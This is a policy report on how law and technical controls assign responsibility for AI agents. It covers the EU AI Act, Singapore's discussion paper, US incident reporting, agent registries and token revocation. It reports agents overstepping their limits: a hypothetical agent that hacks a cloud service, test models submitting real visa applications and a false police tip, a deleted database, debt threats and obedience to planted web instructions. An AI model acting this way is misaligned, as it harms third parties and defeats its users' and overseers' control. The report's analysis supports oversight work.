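The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". A person in the EU who asks an agent to book gym classes, as Andrew did in Australia, is therefore not a deployer. The exclusion depends on the activity, so a shopkeeper who uses the same agent to email suppliers and plan a family holiday is a deployer only for the emails.

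The exclusion makes practical sense because few households could assign trained staff to oversee a chatbot. But a hobbyist's agent can harm a stranger just as much as a company's can. If the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun had been a hobbyist in the EU, they would probably have had no duties under the Act, although the software maintainer could still have sued under other laws.

The small business in the invoice case is a deployer because it uses the agent for work. Debt collection isn't a high-risk area, so the business has none of the deployer duties in the table. The platform has to ensure that the customer knows the emails come from an AI, unless that is obvious. The Act does not require the platform to test whether the agent threatens debtors or to make the agent get approval before publishing their data. The duties would change if the business asked the agent to judge which private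 customers were creditworthy enough to pay later, because credit assessment is on the high-risk list.

Data-protection law gives this customer more protection. Under the GDPR, a "controller" decides why and how to process personal data, and must be able to show that it followed the rules. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing an autonomous agent is itself such a decision, so the controller can't blame the agent. The Dutch tax authority similarly argued that no human had decided to discriminate after its scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit claimants as suspected fraudsters. The country's data-protection regulator rejected that defense.

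The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, but the EU's highest court held in 2003 that the exemption does not cover publishing other people's data on the open internet. A private person whose agent published such data could be a controller without being a deployer.

The employer who repurposes an agent to screen applicants has by far the most duties. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. The Act exempts some narrow preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, such as one that ranks applicants. If Article 25 makes the employer the provider, from December 2027 it must manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, build in human oversight, and assess and register the system. The maximum fine for a small company is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower, so a company with a turnover of €800,000 could be fined up to €24,000.

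Some of these duties are hard for anyone to carry out. A provider has to declare how accurate its high-risk system is, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy requires a clear right answer, which many agents' tasks don't have. Their example is an agent that has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities when allocating limited housing assistance. Two good recruiters could also rank the same ten applicants differently.

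### Duties without information, and harms without a duty

The information that the Act requires often doesn't reach the user. A model provider must inform companies that build on its model, which usually means the platform. Only high-risk systems must come with instructions that include the relevant parts of this information for the deployer, so nobody has to tell the invoice business about the model's known failures. The information the platform receives is also generic. Reed and colleagues note that a model provider must document known biases in its training data, but not how the risks differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

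An employer using a high-risk agent must suspend it if the employer has reason to think the agent poses a risk. Reed and colleagues read this duty as absolute, unlike most of a deployer's other duties, which require only appropriate care. But on a hosted platform, the employer may not see the system prompt or learn that the model has changed. It must keep only the logs it controls, and the platform often controls them instead. A user who monitors the agent closely also creates evidence of what they knew and when. Reed and colleagues warn that users may prefer minimal monitoring because it lets them plausibly claim ignorance.

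In other cases the Act imposes hardly any duties. A private person who runs open-source agent software with an open-weight model on a home computer, for example, is not a deployer. The Act exempts most free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under a few other rules. Providers of open-source models don't have to inform companies that build on their models unless the model poses systemic risk. If this person's agent threatens a neighbor over an unpaid debt, perhaps no one had a duty under the Act to prevent it.

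### Singapore's approach

Singapore has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organizations to limit an agent's powers in advance, make particular people accountable for it, apply technical controls, and help users understand their responsibilities.

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) is a discussion paper on who should pay when an agent causes harm. It draws on a working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community and distinguishes seven roles, including one for companies that supply tools.

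In the paper's main example, Alice wants a place in a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. She has told her agent to ask before taking any high-impact action. Her details are in a document on a cloud service that is down for maintenance. The agent writes in its reasoning that it would have consulted her, but she is asleep and the class might fill up, so it hacks the cloud company's servers. The attack disrupts the service and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers have their identities stolen.

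The group considered what each party controlled and could reasonably have done:

| Party | Reasonable steps |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclose its remaining weaknesses |
| Tool supplier | Perhaps block known harmful websites; the tool itself worked properly |
| Company selling the assistant | Test the agent, provide ways to oversee it and disclose the remaining risks |
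| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first, which she did, and monitor it to some extent |
| Cloud company | Take normal security measures, and possibly guard against agents in particular |

Alice would have to meet the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". The group doubted that she should have to watch the agent constantly, since that would be a large burden on the user of a product built to work alone. It also recognized that the hack could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care.

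The group disagreed about strict liability. Its advantage is that victims could claim from any of several companies, which would then divide the cost among themselves. Some members worried that companies would face open-ended claims, because an agent can spread harm in ways nobody predicts. Others feared that users would become careless and that the law would treat careful developers the same as careless ones. This last concern seems overstated, because a developer whose agents cause fewer accidents pays less. The concern about open-ended claims is more serious.

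The paper discusses several compromises, such as a cap on damages, a rule only for high-risk uses, or a limit of one or two "hops" from the agent, but recommends none of them. In Alice's case, the cloud company would presumably be one hop away and the identity-theft victims two. Singapore's strict product liability is narrow and doesn't cover losses from AI, so for now Alice's victims would probably have to prove negligence.

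### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's financial rules put responsibility firmly on the user. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) holds regulated firms responsible for outcomes, and some senior managers are personally responsible too, so a bank has good reason to supervise its agent closely. Reed and colleagues find that the standard is less strict in practice, because regulators are often lenient with firms that followed official guidance. In earlier papers, the FCA suggested that it would not accept an AI's autonomy as an excuse, but its 2026 Mills Review left the issue to future reform.

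The UK is also beginning to extend duties to companies that supply regulated firms. Reed and colleagues expect the UK to designate the major AI providers as "critical third parties" to the financial system by the end of 2026, which would impose governance duties on them. These rules protect banks' customers but not someone who receives threats from a small business's agent.

China's interim measures on generative AI, issued in 2023, put most of the responsibility on whoever offers a service to the public, including through an API. That company is responsible for generated content as if it had produced it itself. If it finds a customer using the service illegally, it must act, for example by restricting or suspending the service, and report the matter. In the invoice case, both the platform and the model provider could fall under these rules. But the measures predate today's agents and deal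 much more with content than with actions such as payments or deletions.

### The White House's demand for incident reports

The clearest federal demand on AI companies in the United States arose from an incident described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). An Anthropic model in testing was supposed to complete a practice copy of a visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them.

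After a disclosure by Anthropic in October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm. The task force called this a national security obligation, but its statement included no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

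The demand doesn't appear to be legally binding. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on October 15. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. President Trump has called his accord with leading AI companies "morally binding", which implies that it isn't legally binding, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as a "nonbinding accord". The six signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

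The companies still have reasons to cooperate. One of the task force's four leaders is Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, which can investigate companies under existing law. In December the signatories agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

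In November, administration task force officials also urged agencies to limit enforcement over cybersecurity incidents for at least 12 months so that companies would report them, according to an anonymous official quoted in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). Hoefer explains that companies might otherwise hold back because plaintiffs or prosecutors could also use a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew.

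User-configured agents are mostly outside this effort because the agencies' practices cover the training and evaluation of advanced agents, not their everyday use by customers. According to Hoefer, the agencies count it as a control incident when an agent breaches its operator's safeguards by doing something major that nobody asked for. The deletion of PocketOS's database resembles such an incident, but it happened at a customer's business.

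A duty to report immediately also has little effect until someone notices the incident. Another Anthropic test model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company didn't detect it until late September. A model provider would find it even harder to notice what customers' agents do, because it usually can't see what happens in the customers' accounts.

### Should the duties fall mainly on model providers?

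The strongest argument for regulating model providers is efficiency. If a provider trains a model to refuse to make threats, that protects people from every agent that uses the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a provider can control prohibited content and sensitive training data more reliably than thousands of platforms with overlapping safeguards. Model providers also tend to have more money and expertise. If the law gives them no duties, they can use contracts to pass the risk down the chain until it reaches the user.

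Gardhouse and colleagues also give the main reply, which is that some risks arise only after someone adds tools, settings and a place to work. In Anthropic's experiments with an AI-run vending machine, for example, the agent did much better in the company's own offices with newer models and better oversight. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, behavior that the tests in Anthropic's offices had not revealed. The *SNARE* experiment also supports this reply, since the platform accounted for more of the variation in overstepping than the model did.

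The reply is a good reason to place duties on more than the model provider, but it doesn't excuse the provider. Threatening a debtor is wrong in almost any setting, so the provider can train the model not to do it, and test that it doesn't, without knowing who will use it. Whether an agent should publish a file without asking depends on the job and on the accounts it can access, and the platform knows these much better than the provider does. The AI Act requires the platform to build in human oversight only for high-risk systems, which don't include an agent that chases invoices.

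## Registering agents and tying them to a responsible person

Negligence, product liability and the AI Act all place duties on a person or a company, who must be identified before those duties can be enforced. In the invoice case this is easy because the threats came from the business's own email address. It was harder for Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom an agent called MJ Rathbun attacked in a blog post. The agent's operator eventually came forward, but anonymously. If Shambaugh had wanted to sue, he would probably have needed a court to make GitHub or another company reveal who held the account.

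Liability also deters people less when they don't expect to be found. If an operator expects to be traced one time in ten, a $40,000 loss to a stranger costs the operator $4,000 on average. A $5,000 precaution that would certainly prevent the loss then costs the operator more than it saves them.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses the term "thin" identification for connecting an AI's acts to a human, and compares it to the checks banks make on their customers. In its fictional example, set in 2030, a man accepts an app's offer to speed up his home internet. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defense contractor's connection. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognizes the version of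 Claude recorded in the logs. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect some people to encourage this confusion, since anyone who might be liable for an agent has a reason to make it hard to trace.

### Seven steps from an agent to a person

A registration scheme would establish the connection before anything goes wrong. Suppose a shopkeeper wants an agent to reorder paper from a supplier. A complete scheme would work like this:

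1. The registry defines what counts as one agent, such as one user's agent on one platform.
2. The platform verifies who the shopkeeper is, perhaps against a business register.
3. The registry issues an agent identifier, which is a unique number, and a credential, which proves the agent's right to use that number.
4. The shopkeeper sets the agent's permissions, for example to spend up to $200 a month on paper until the end of the year.
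5. The agent software presents the credential to the supplier's site, which checks it and the permissions.
6. The platform and the supplier both log the order with the identifier.
7. If the order turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator with legal authority gives the identifier to the registry and gets the shopkeeper's name.

The credential usually relies on a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent software signs each request with a private key, and the supplier checks the signature with the matching public key. Someone who copies the identifier can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

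Some financial firms call these checks "know your agent". *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends asking which legal person is ultimately responsible for an agent, what it can do, what it is permitted to do, and who can pause it or dispute its actions. NIST, the US standards agency, has begun work on identity for agents. But *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that companies increasingly issue identifiers in their own formats, so a supplier might have to support many formats.

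### Where the steps fail

Copies make it hard to define what counts as one agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each "instance", which is roughly one chat session with one user. This would let an investigator tell a misbehaving session from the others. But if 10,000 businesses each run 20 jobs a day and every job starts 17 copies, the copies alone need 3.4 million identifiers a day. Software can issue that many, but it is too many for people to review. Registering one agent per user is more manageable, although an investigator would then need the platform's logs to find out which copy did the damage.

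A registered agent can also change completely while keeping its registration number. Its user can rewrite its persona, and OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own. Requiring a new registration after every edit would be impractical. The platform could instead record each version of the settings and when it took effect, which would also help anyone replaying an incident later.

Shared accounts weaken the check on who is responsible for an agent, because if five employees use one login, the registry has one name for all of them. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a related problem in consumer finance, where companies ran agents on general-purpose software accounts with far more permissions than any single task needed. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organizations now have AI agents in use without official approval, and a company can't register an agent it doesn't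 know about.

A thief with a copy of the private key can act under the shopkeeper's number. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends credentials that expire, cover limited tasks and can't be transferred by the agent. Cloud companies would tie each credential to the computing environment it was meant for, so it wouldn't work elsewhere.

These measures do little against planted instructions. If the agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page, the agent, its credential and its computer are all genuine, and the log still links its actions to the shopkeeper. Chan and colleagues warn that investigators should not treat an identifier as conclusive evidence, because an innocent user may lack the money or expertise to show what happened.

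Permissions can control some acts much better than others. Software can easily check whether an order costs less than $200, but checking whether an email is a threat is much harder, because an email server handles a threat and a polite reminder the same way.

The remaining steps depend on other people's cooperation. If the supplier accepts any visitor, an unregistered agent can order paper too. When one agent passes work to another, the log may not show which made the decision. An investigator gets no name if the registry is in a country that ignores the request, or if the platform has already deleted its records.

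### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on July 21, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the commerce committee. The bill would give people a right to delegate, letting them choose an agent to act for them on the largest websites and online services. A discussion draft that Warner's office released in June, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, covers services with more than 50 million US customers. (The draft calls these "large online platforms", but in this report they are outside sites, not the platforms that host agents.) Under the draft, these services would have to let registered agents shop, post and change settings on the same terms as a user.

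Under the draft, a company that offers agents would have to register with the FTC before its agents could use this access. The FTC could let the company register by attesting to its own compliance, and the FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. In a summary, the senator's office promises regulation that can quickly approve innovative services and curb harmful ones, but an agent's model could change several times within those 180 days.

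Warner's office describes the registry as one of "trusted AI agents" in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), but the draft bill registers the companies that offer agents, not each agent or its user. An investigator could find the company in the registry but would need its records to identify the user. People who run their own agents count as providers and would have to register. MJ Rathbun's operator might therefore have been on the list, but only if the agent used a site that the bill covers.

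The draft also creates duties that no contract could waive. An agent would have to:

- protect the user's data, and not use it for advertising
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, or causing the user foreseeable harm
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records and show them to the user on request
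- get the user's express permission before passing its authority to another company's AI

For users, this would be a big improvement on the consumer terms that Loyal Agents reviewed, none of which accepted a duty of loyalty. But most of these duties protect the user, not the people the agent deals with. An agent that lied to a hotel to get its user a refund could still be loyal. The user could also tell the agent to delete some of its records, which may be good for privacy but would also help a user who had something to hide.

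The FTC would deregister a provider if the provider or one of its agents violated the duties. This is a powerful threat, since the provider's agents would lose their guaranteed access to every covered site. But if a provider had two million users, deregistering it over a few agents' misconduct would also disrupt the work of users whose agents had done nothing wrong.

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that the technology is ready. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), she writes that reliable records of what an agent did and why are not yet available, and that even a willing provider may be unable to keep its agents loyal. She also worries about the FTC's independence, because in 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners. A politicized agency could use a registry to decide which companies' agents get access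 to the biggest websites.

### When a registered agent goes too far

S. 5051 does not settle who bears the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, it also does not address when an agent can legally bind its user. The firm's example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs much more than expected.

Suppose the user expected to pay $250 a night for a hotel, and the agent makes a nonrefundable three-night booking at $900 a night, which costs $1,950 more in total. The hotel relied on a valid credential, which is good evidence that the agent had apparent authority. The user never approved the price, but the agent's provider can argue that the user's instruction was vague. US law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit-card charges to $50, but a charge may not count as unauthorized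 if the cardholder gave the agent the card.

The FTC could penalize the provider for breaking its duties, and the draft would count each affected user as a separate violation. But the draft gives the user no right to sue for the $1,950. It calls for a group of federal agencies to propose ways to protect only businesses and the government from harm caused by agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill is written on the assumption that agents will use a separate entrance to a site, and doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser, as Comet does on Amazon.

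### Giving the agent its own company

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, to deal with both identification and losses. Humans would own it and AIs would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their names, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

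Each A-corp would have a unique number and a private key. The AI in charge could use the key to issue limited permissions to other AIs, such as letting one copy inspect network settings and another spend up to $100. Any act that carried the A-corp's signature would legally be the A-corp's act. The A-corp couldn't escape a contract or a lawsuit by arguing that a subordinate AI had exceeded its authority.

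This solves the problem of copies, because the supplier doesn't have to know whether 17 copies count as one agent or 17 if they all sign for the same A-corp. In the hotel example, the A-corp would owe the full price of the booking.

An A-corp might not have enough money to pay a claim. Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability, so owners would normally lose only what they had put into the A-corp. If the business in the invoice case ran its agent through an A-corp holding $2,000, the customer might recover only $2,000 of the $40,000. To recover the rest, the customer would also have to persuade a court to hold the owners liable, for example because they gave the company too little money, mixed its assets with their own or ordered the wrongdoing themselves.

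The paper defends limited liability on the grounds that it would encourage people to use A-corps, and that making owners pay does not deter harm they couldn't reasonably have prevented. It is open to changing the rule if it works badly. A minimum level of insurance would help more than waiting to see whether it does, since insurance would pay the customer without exposing the owner to unlimited losses.

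The A-corp proposal also has a more ambitious aim, called "thick" identification, which is for the law to influence AIs directly. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so the AIs running an A-corp would have a reason to protect its assets, share control only with AIs they trusted and avoid lawsuits. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt. This is the most speculative part of the proposal because it assumes that agents will weigh a company's future against their immediate task. An invoice agent told "do not stop" might still threaten a debtor, even if its A-corp could lose all its assets as a result.

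### Certificates, identifiers and signed requests

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes "certified delegation", under which an outside site couldn't refuse a certified agent merely because it was automated, though it could refuse an uncertified one. To qualify, an agent would have to work within the user's explicit authorization, collect only necessary data, respect limits on how often it contacts a site, and keep logs. Its provider would have to be ready to handle security incidents and accept responsibility for failures.

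Outside sites could issue the certificates themselves. They know their own systems best but could use safety as an excuse to exclude competitors. A government agency would be more impartial but might be slow. Zhang and Xu lean toward independent auditors under public oversight, especially when a site competes with the agents it would be judging.

They also built an economic model of the choice. In a simulation loosely based on Amazon and Perplexity, the value lost because of poor incentives falls from 20.2 percent when sites have a free veto to 9.6 percent under certification. They stress that the inputs are illustrative. Greater investment in agents contributes $3.73 billion a year to the gain, while lower risk contributes only $0.05 billion. The simulation therefore supports giving agents access, but not the claim that certification would make them much safer.

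Chan and colleagues' identifiers are more useful for investigators. Each would link to a description of the AI system, its past incidents, and any agents that created the instance or that it created. Suppose someone's agent creates other agents through several companies and has them make scam calls. A telephone company could record each caller's identifier, and the police could follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that internet addresses might lead to the same person, so the identifiers may only save time. Users could also break the links by pasting an old conversation into a new session.

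Payment companies already use a simpler scheme. In October 2025 Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop, and the shop checks the signature against a published key. The signature expires quickly and works only at that shop, so a thief can't reuse it elsewhere. In December 2025 Visa reported that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases started by agents. This was a small trial for a company that handles more than 200 billion payments a year.

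| Scheme | Who registers or obtains approval | Who answers if the agent causes a loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | The company offering the agent, or a user who runs their own | The provider answers to the FTC for breaches of duty; no rule on who bears the loss |
| A-corp | The human owner | The A-corp, up to the value of its assets; the owner in some cases |
| Certified delegation | The company offering the agent | That company for unsafe or unauthorized acts; the user for deliberate misuse; the certifier for gross negligence |
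| Instance identifiers | The company running the agent | Whoever is liable under existing law |
| Visa's protocol | The company offering the agent | Whoever is liable under existing law and card rules |

Under certified delegation, an outside site is also responsible if it unfairly excludes certified agents or is careless about security. None of the five schemes has a separate rule for a model provider that only supplies the model. A scheme might cover the provider if it also offers the agent, but otherwise the injured person would have to rely on negligence or product liability law.

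### Privacy, cost, small developers and evasion

Sites could use a permanent identifier like a tracking cookie, comparing records to build a detailed picture of what a person's agent buys and reads. A government could also force the registry to name the agent's user. The usual reply is to show sites only a number and require a legal order before anyone sees the name. A registry could go further and issue a different number for each site. But if one faulty agent then flooded five sites with requests, the sites couldn't tell that the requests came from the same agent. Only the registry could connect the numbers, so it would have to respond to complaints quickly.

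Certification can also cost small companies more per user. If an audit costs $50,000, that is five cents per user for a company with a million users but $100 per user for a company with 500. To reduce the burden, Zhang and Xu would require only light checks for tasks like comparing products and reserve stricter ones for payments and messages to other people. Chan and colleagues similarly think identifiers are most useful when agents make large payments or contact humans. An invoice agent would be in the strict category under either approach.

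Small developers and people who run their own agents might still be shut out. The draft AI AGENT Act would help by allowing self-attestation, though that means trusting companies' claims about themselves until someone checks them. Chan and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which automatically gives websites free security certificates. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address but doesn't check who the applicant is. A similar service could give a hobbyist's agent a valid identifier, but an investigator would still need someone to have checked the hobbyist's name.

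The most obvious objection is that criminals won't register, or could borrow someone else's identifier, much as a teenager gets an adult to buy alcohol. Supporters reply that businesses can demand registration where it matters. A telephone company, for example, could require an identifier before letting an agent make calls. Arbel and colleagues would impose mandates at chokepoints such as access to computing power.

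Stricter requirements stop more evasion but exclude more honest developers. Chan and colleagues would still let unidentified agents use services, perhaps with limits on how often. This seems a sensible compromise for many services, because a limit of 20 calls a day would cripple a scam operation but barely affect a hobbyist. Such a limit wouldn't work for bank transfers, where one call could empty an account.

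### Certified delegation in the invoice case

Suppose the agent in the invoice case needs a certificate to use the business's email account and website, which outside companies host, and the platform that offers the agent applies for it. Zhang and Xu want users to give extra confirmation before an agent sends messages that materially affect other people. A careful certifier would therefore object to the platform's line discouraging confirmation, and might refuse the certificate until the platform removed it. The replays suggest that removing the line would prevent most of the harm.

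The business would also have to authorize each task separately. Permission to email debtors wouldn't let the agent publish anything, so the website's host should block the attempt to post the customer's data. The threats are harder to stop because the agent has permission to send emails.

If the customer still lost $40,000, the platform would be primarily responsible under Zhang and Xu's principles, which cover "unsafe automation under its control". The business told the agent not to stop, but that isn't a fraudulent instruction or a deliberate misuse. The business would be in a worse position if it had knowingly overridden a warning before the emails went out. Zhang and Xu are proposing these principles, which are not existing law, and they accept that their model doesn't prove this division of responsibility is the best one.

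Zhang and Xu also suggest that providers of high-risk agents might need insurance or a bond, which is money set aside to pay claims. If the platform had posted a $25,000 bond, the customer could collect that amount after proving the claim, even if the platform was bankrupt, but would have to seek the other $15,000 elsewhere.

The customer already knew whose agent it was, so certification mainly provides a safer default, a better log and some money. An identifier would matter more if the agent had opened a free email account under an invented name and sent the threats from there. The customer would then not know whom to sue, unless the email company had required a credential to open the account.

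## Revoking an agent's access and stopping it

Stopping the agent after its first threat would have helped the customer in the invoice case more than suing someone after the threats had ended. The business, the platform, the model provider, and the company that hosts the business's email or website each had some power to stop it. Each controls something different that the agent needs, so part of the agent's work can continue if only one of them acts.

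| Who acts | What they do | What stops | How fast | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Disconnects an account or changes a password | The agent's use of that account | At once if the service checks every request; otherwise when the agent's current login expires | Its use of other accounts, and jobs it has already scheduled elsewhere |
| Platform | Suspends the agent or the user's account | New tool instructions on that platform | Usually seconds, though an action under way may finish | Agents at other companies that received part of the job, and any copied passwords |
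| Model provider | Disables the key or the account | New replies from its models | Usually at the next request | Scripts that need no model, and the same agent on another company's model |
| Outside site | Blocks the account, credential or internet address | Visits to that site | Usually at the next request | Everything elsewhere, and visits from a new account |

Disabling a model key may not stop an agent or the tasks it has already scheduled. If the agent has set up a daily reminder with an email service, the service can keep sending it without a model. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun rotated among models from several providers, so a ban by one provider probably wouldn't have stopped the agent.

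Revoking access can also stop many more agents than the provider intends. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6 percent for organizations that run agents on shared API keys, and disabling a shared key stops every agent that uses it. A whole model can also become unavailable, as happened to Anthropic's models during a two-week dispute with the Trump administration that ended around July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Agents that could run only on the affected models had to wait, regardless of what their users had done.

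PocketOS's agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds, too quickly for any of these powers to have saved it. They are more useful against harm that builds up over time, such as a series of threats.

### Why a stopped agent can still act

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. None fully guaranteed that a paused, cancelled or timed-out job would have no further effects. The basic tests used simple programs with no AI model, so any failure in them came from the framework.

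Five of the frameworks can pause an action until a person approves it, but in all five, another action from the same step could go ahead during the pause. For example, an invoice agent might publish the customer's data while it waits for the business to approve an email, so the data could be online even if the business rejects the email.

When Khan connected real models to the unmodified frameworks, actions got through in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural benchmark tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the flaw wasn't triggered. Khan's fix is to send every action through a separate gate. The gate blocked all the violations found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it can't block an action that bypasses it.

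Agents that run for days leave more unfinished work that can continue after they are stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that makes a reservation with an outside service and puts a message in a queue to complete it. The person in charge cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the program exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so another program can still complete the reservation.

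Zhu and Wang propose first preventing the agent from granting new permissions. Each service that could still act for it would then block further actions and account for everything it had already accepted. In a small set of simulated tests, these blocks stopped a scheduled action that went through in three runs without them. If a service can't confirm that it has finished, the system reports the result as indeterminate. This is more accurate than reporting "agent stopped", and it gives the user a reason to check that service.

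### A one-hour token and 600 more calls

How quickly a user can withdraw access depends on the credential. A long-lived key works until someone disables it, so a forgotten copy can keep working for months, whereas a token expires by itself. Many services use OAuth, the standard behind many "connect your account" buttons. OAuth can give an agent a short-lived access token for making requests and a refresh token for getting new access tokens.

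*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two main designs for access tokens. One is a reference that the service looks up with the issuer whenever the agent presents it, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. The other contains its own permissions and expiry time, so the service can accept it without contacting the issuer. This is faster, but the service can't detect that the user has revoked the token.

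The OAuth guide *Revoking Access* describes two ways to revoke a self-contained token: the issuer can refuse to renew it and wait for it to expire, or send services a list of revoked tokens. The standard requires support for revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. After a user clicks "disconnect", an agent may therefore keep its access until its current token expires.

Suppose the invoice agent makes ten calls a minute to the business's email service. It gets a new token at 2:00 p.m., and the business disconnects it moments later:

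| Design | Most further calls | Latest time the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, no checks | 600 | 3:00 |
| Five-minute token, no checks | 50 | 2:05 |
| One-hour token, with a revocation list updated every minute | 10 | 2:01 |
| One-hour token limited to 20 calls | 20 | 2:02 |
| Check with the issuer at every call | None, apart from a call already under way | 2:00 |

If the business had waited until 2:30 to disconnect the agent, the one-hour token would have allowed 300 more calls.

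Faster revocation can make an agent slower and less reliable. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that five-minute tokens need 12 renewals an hour, each of which can delay the agent. Checking every call requires 600 lookups an hour, and the agent can't work if the issuer's server is down. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, recommends tokens that last less than an hour over building a revocation system.

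The 600 calls follow from a formula in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026), which multiplies the agent's speed by the token's lifetime. A lifetime that is harmless for a person clicking once a second can be dangerous for software. In Parakhin's simulation, an agent making 100 calls per time step with a token that lasted 60 steps made 6,000 calls after revocation. Checking tokens on use reduced that only to 2,400 because the checks lagged, while sending out revocations immediately reduced it to 500. Limiting each token to 50 calls held the total to 50, and would have done so at any agent speed.

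But the number of calls is a poor measure of harm. Publishing the customer's data takes one call, so a limit of 20 calls wouldn't prevent it. A sensible service would check with the issuer before an agent publishes or pays for anything, and rely on expiry when the agent is only reading.

### Passing a revocation down the chain

Revocation becomes harder when an agent has delegated part of its job. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, calls this problem "largely unsolved". Suppose the invoice agent gives a search agent permission to read the customer file, and the search agent passes some of that permission to an address checker at a third company. If services accept the agents' tokens without contacting the issuer, the other two can keep reading the file after the business disconnects the invoice agent.

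Several designs try to prevent this:

- AIP doesn't let a delegated token outlast the one it came from. If the invoice agent's token expires at 3:00, so do the others.
- *xChk* (2026) revokes an agent's descendants and their keys when someone deletes the agent. This is simple, but it relies on one system having a record of the whole family.
- *AgentCap* (2026) checks every link in the chain for revocation whenever an agent presents its token. Longer chains need more checks.
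- The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets companies notify one another of revocations in near real time, provided they have all adopted it.
- Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, drafts a standard request for revoking all of a user's tokens at one issuer. It would suit an emergency, but would also disconnect the user's other software.

Revoking too much is also a problem. The address checker might also work for a second business that has done nothing wrong. Deleting it would interrupt that business's work, but leaving it alone could let it finish the first business's job. *VERA* (2026) therefore revokes a particular link and keeps any agent that still has valid permission from someone else. Zhu and Wang add that the address checker should continue only after the system has explicitly moved its work to the second business's permission. Otherwise it could keep using the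 first business's authority while appearing to act under the second's.

Timing also matters when a system checks an agent's entry in a registry. *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems* (Li, Cai and Bai, 2026) describes a healthcare prototype that repeats the check at each permission request and each log entry, so removing an agent from the registry can take effect in the middle of a job.

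### How providers use bans

Anthropic can warn, suspend or terminate users who break its usage policy, its terms or its rules on supported regions. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that total doesn't distinguish agents from ordinary chats. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and investigations.

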